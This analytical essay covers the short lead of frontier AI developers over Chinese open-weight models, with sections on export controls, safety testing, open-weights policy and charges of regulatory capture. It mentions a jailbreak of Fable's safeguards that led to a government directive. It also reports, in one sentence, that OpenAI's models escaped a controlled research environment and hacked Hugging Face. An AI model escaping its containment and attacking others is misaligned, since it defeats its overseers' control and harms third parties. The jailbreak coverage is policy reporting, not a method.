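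Even when investigators know that an attacker used AI, they may not be able to tell which model it was, because an exploit doesn't contain a record of what wrote it. The maker of a closed model can search its own logs, and on 5 May Amodei said that Anthropic had caught Chinese state-linked hackers using Claude about six months earlier. Z.ai has no such logs when someone runs GLM-5.3 on private machines. Known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if open ones do more of the damage, so the lack of public cases involving GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that attackers were not using it.

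## What a short lead means for competition and regulation

In the April interview where he made the forecast, Amodei also said it would be dangerous for any one company or country to control technology like Mythos alone. He wanted mandatory tests for AI models, comparable to the safety rules for cars. If others match each new model within six to twelve months, no developer can keep a new ability to itself for long, which makes sole control less of a concern. But the tests would then soon have to cover developers in other countries.

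### Sole control and safety tests

Lapshin and Kotova report that some analysts thought Mythos had given Anthropic the capabilities of a state. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was also worried about concentrated power. But according to Fortune (2026), he estimated in April that Chinese models were about six months behind, and warned that open models could end up more dangerous than Mythos because anyone can modify and run them.

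If others match Mythos sooner, there is less reason to fear Anthropic's exclusive control but more reason to fear what someone else might do with an equivalent model. A short lag doesn't end exclusive control, however, because a developer that stays seven months ahead always has seven months' worth of ability that its followers lack, even though they eventually reach every level it has passed.

Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders time, but it could not keep the ability scarce, because other developers were already building their own models. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark calling Mythos "not a special model" and predicting that Chinese open-source models would have the same capabilities within a year and a half. The ability would have stayed scarce only if every developer that reached it withheld its model. If five developers reach the Mythos level within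 a year and each has an independent 80% chance of withholding, the chance that all five do so is only about a third, and nobody can reverse a release of open weights.

In April Amodei suggested that a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by AI companies, could set the standards for testing. He compared this to checking whether a car has brakes, airbags and seat belts. In an essay published on 10 June, he went much further and called for a legal power to block or deter dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder lists the four risks he wanted independent testers to examine: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He now cited the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they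 enter service, as the example to follow. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposed that developers protect their models' weights from theft, and warned against giving regulators overly broad powers.

Amodei wrote that the government's first steps were at least a year behind AI's progress. If Congress had started work on a law in response to Mythos in April 2026 and taken a year to pass it, the law would have been late by his own forecast, because he expected Chinese developers to have the same ability by about then.

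### Cheap models and the price of being ahead

The short lead became a commercial problem for American companies when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40% less. Fortune gives K3's price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable. Older Chinese models were even cheaper, at $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4.

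Cloutier and colleagues describe the resulting fear that if open models stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, customers will treat AI models as interchangeable and closed developers will lose their profit margins. Axios saw a threat to these developers' enormous valuations and to the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Some customers appeared to be switching. By August, Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume had presumably grown since then.

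The usual reply is that customers pay for the newest abilities. A leader that keeps improving always has a model some months ahead of the free ones, so its margin depends on how much that lead is worth to customers. A company that pays a programmer $100 an hour can easily justify an extra $35 per million tokens if the better model saves a few hours of corrections. It has little reason to pay extra for sorting emails, which an older model can do well enough.

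Anthropic's sales support the reply so far. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by mid-August, up from $47 billion in May. K3's weights had been public for only three weeks by then, too short a time for many companies to switch. But revenue grew even though DeepSeek V4 had been available since late April at less than 2% of Fable's price.

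Prices changed during the autumn. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) compares what a customer would pay each month for 30 million input tokens plus 30 million output tokens. The figures below for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 come from the same calculation, using earlier list prices from IntuitionLabs (2026).

| Model | Monthly cost |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | $1,800 |
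| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | $1,440 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $900 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $720 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $720 |
| Kimi K3 | $540 |

Anthropic's prices fell by a fifth in both lines, a real cut but far from a collapse. Competition from OpenAI, whose best model costs the same as Fable 5.2, could explain the cut as well as competition from China could. Meanwhile, Moonshot was charging more. K3 cost over three times as much per output token as GLM-5.2, and the Highspeed version of K3.1 Pro cost as much as Opus 5.5. Chinese developers seem to raise their prices as they approach the frontier, which would make sense if customers pay for ability. These prices are per token, though, and at the same price per token, a model that needs twice as many tokens for a task costs twice as much to use.

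Open weights should push prices down further, because any company with the hardware can offer the same model and undercut its developer. Moonshot has limited such competition for K3. IntuitionLabs reports that under the model's licence, a company selling access to it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once the company's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. The Business Times reports that American measures against distillation and the use of overseas chips threaten Chinese companies' ability to develop competitive models much more cheaply.

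The closed developers' business had survived as of December despite their short lead, but the short lead had made it depend on staying ahead. Anthropic would therefore have more to lose from pausing its releases than it would if it led by several years.

### The June directive

Two days after Amodei asked for a legal power to block dangerous models, the US government used a different power, export control, against two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order, which arrived on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. The law firm Greenberg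 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says AI companies might now need to check their users' nationality because of the order.

The letter didn't explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and said the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It named GPT-5.5 as one model with the same level of ability. It warned that by the same standard, the government would have to stop every new frontier model.

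Anthropic's complaint follows from a short lag. Recalling one model protects people only while the alternatives are worse, and by June other models could do the tasks in that demonstration. The government's worry was also reasonable. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, and Fable and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Such a jailbreak would give hundreds of millions of users access to a model much stronger than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

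The Next Web reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders. On 13 June Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, which said that Anthropic had agreed to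 look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. In June, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for such testing, in which a developer offers a model to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The standoff moved Anthropic closer to the testing Amodei wanted, but without the statute, published standards or right of appeal that would make it predictable.

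European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access to American models a "kill switch", and Kahn cites a Financial Times report that Britain was studying what losing that access would cost its economy. Every recall of an American model gives foreign customers another reason to choose a Chinese one that nobody can switch off. They give up less by doing so when the Chinese model is only a few months behind.

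### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones, although the United States had no detailed standards yet. OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and some officials were considering banning American companies from using them.

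On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive promoted it (Lichtenberg, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026). The companies argue that open models let small companies and universities use advanced AI without training their own, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also think outsiders can find and correct weaknesses in open models more easily, whereas a few closed models become "single points of failure".

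One incident that summer illustrated how filters hinder defenders when they cannot tell an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Next Web reports that American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so GLM-5.2 did the work instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions.

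Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as "the only frontier AI lab" to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the company had argued that restricting its model would not remove the ability from the world, and the letter made the same argument about open weights.

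The comparison is fair up to a point. Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could monitor and withdraw, and never proposed releasing the weights. The Next Web accepts that this position is coherent but adds that it is very convenient for the company.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic, writing that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

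Chip controls and action on distillation would lengthen the lag, while testing is meant to make models safer however long the lag is. Testing has advanced the least. The United States tightened its chip rules in November, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the company said in October it had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning text others could extract from Claude.

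Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Software favours defenders more, because they can repair a flaw in days and send the repair to every user at once. But most of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported in 2026 had no recorded repair by November, so defenders do not automatically benefit from that speed.

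Testing could still work like a ban for the strongest open models. If a regulator required every model with Mythos-level cyber skill to resist misuse, Anthropic could pass by adding filters and monitoring its customers. A developer that publishes weights can't rely on either measure, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in AISI's cyber tests, would fail. Amodei wrote that testing should decide whether open models pose a greater risk, and that new training methods might make them safer. Unless such methods work, his critics are right to expect that a neutral rule would keep the most capable open models off the market. Whether that would be a flaw in the rule or its intended effect depends on how dangerous those models are.

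### The charge of self-interest

Accusations that Anthropic's warnings serve its business predate Mythos. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes Nvidia's complaint that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Regulatory capture means that an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. Amodei had just called the idea that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie". In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

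Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Kahn, he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks argued that developers would wait a long time for approval of their models, and that the United States would fall behind because China would not adopt the same rules. He considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

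Amodei's point about queues is stronger if the lead is short. If testing held back every American model for 30 days and Chinese developers released theirs without delay, a six-month lead in release dates would shrink by about a sixth, and a twelve-month lead by about a twelfth. But developers can keep building the next model while testers examine the last one, so the delay would reduce American companies' sales more than it slowed their technical progress.

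Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Its record in Massachusetts gives this some support. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

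These exemptions answer the charge for start-ups, but not for a company like Moonshot, which is too advanced to be exempt and sells a cheaper alternative to Claude. A rule can also benefit Anthropic without exempting it, since a company with $65 billion in annual revenue can pay for tests that a smaller frontier developer would struggle to afford. Kahn compares the industry with restaurants, where large chains find it easier to comply with food safety rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. This comparison makes the AI industry look easier to enter than it is, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

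The critics have commercial interests too. CTB with Zhou Zhou point out that Nvidia benefits when more companies run open models on its chips, and report that it had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of such models. Nvidia would also lose sales under the chip controls Amodei wants. Venture capitalists gain when the start-ups they back can build on cheap models. Almost everyone who signed or refused to sign the July letter held a position that suited their business, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

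### What his interest says about the forecast

Amodei's statement that others would match Mythos within six to twelve months is evidence about the lag only to the extent that he would have given a different figure if he had believed something different. If his interests would have led him to say "six to twelve months" whatever he believed, his statement is not evidence about the lag.

It isn't clear whether a short or a long estimate would have served Amodei better. A short lag makes testing and chip controls seem urgent, and makes early access to Mythos more valuable to the companies that have it. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors would rather hear that its best product will have no equal for years than that free models will match it within a year. Because these motives conflict, nobody can correct for his bias by simply adding or subtracting a few months.

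Other people's estimates from the same spring are a better check. Curtis, in *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent put America's lead at three to six months, and Bengio put it at about six. Bessent had reason to exaggerate the lead, because he was arguing that Mythos would keep the United States ahead of China, yet his figure was shorter than Amodei's. Bessent and Bengio were estimating the existing lag, though, not the time needed to match Mythos. Clark, Amodei's co-founder, shares his commercial interests but thought Chinese open models could take up to 18 months, which suggests that those interests didn't determine the two founders' estimates.

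By December there was also direct evidence from AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which is informative regardless of Amodei's forecast. His interests matter more for claims that outsiders cannot yet check, so Anthropic's September announcement that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview deserved more caution than AISI's finding.

### How Beijing saw it

In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese officials privately feared the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon while China had no access to it. Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump within weeks.

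China publicly presented itself as the champion of open AI. Lichtenberg reports that Xi told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". The day before, 29 countries had agreed to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in the city. Openness was a good argument for a country whose companies were giving away their weights while an American company withheld its best model. Withholding Mythos also gave Beijing a reason to help its own developers catch up. If Chinese officials thought the model was a potential weapon, they were unlikely to accept not having an equivalent for long.

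China's commitment to openness has limits. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

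The draft rule would come too late to stop the release of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were already public or due out before any final rule. For later models, even simplified licensing could let officials delay or refuse a release. If they did so for a model that matched Mythos at exploiting software vulnerabilities, Amodei's forecast could come true for Chinese developers but not for open-source developers.

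### Testing models from another country

A national regulator can stop domestic companies from selling a model that fails its safety tests, but it cannot keep published model weights from people who intend to break the law. Safety tests work for cars because a foreign manufacturer has to bring its cars through a port and register them before anyone can drive them. People can download model weights without any such check, and an attacker in one country can use them against a hospital in another.

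Two American proposals from autumn 2026 would restrict the government's use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using them. A provision in the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Pentagon and cover models derived from Chinese ones. CTB with Zhou Zhou note that neither was law in mid-October, and that the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models from its commercial market. These measures could protect agencies from hidden faults in the software they use, but they would not stop an attacker from running the same model on a rented server.

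Testing foreign models is still useful after they are released. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week, before Moonshot had published its weights, and defenders learned from the results what attackers would soon be able to do. The institutes could not have blocked the release, but a week's notice of a model's abilities can help a company decide how quickly to install security fixes.

Governments also have some leverage over foreign developers who want customers abroad. If American and European cloud companies could host only models that had passed a test, Moonshot would have a reason to submit K3's successor before release. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training. These steps achieved little, but they suggest that Chinese developers care about misuse, or at least about how others see it. A required test would have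 to be strict enough to fail models despite such precautions. A developer whose model failed would then have to choose between losing those customers and publishing anyway.

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. According to Willison, Amodei joined more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies on 28 July in asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Bengio also thinks an agreement with China is necessary, because an attack using these models could hit any country.

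Governments would find it harder to agree on restricting AI's cyber capabilities than its biological ones. Almost no government has a use for a pandemic, but many use hacking for espionage and war, and a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for intelligence agencies. The United States and China could agree to keep the strongest cyber models away from criminals while each kept its own. They would have to agree quickly, because once a company in either country publishes the weights of one such model, criminals can get it too.
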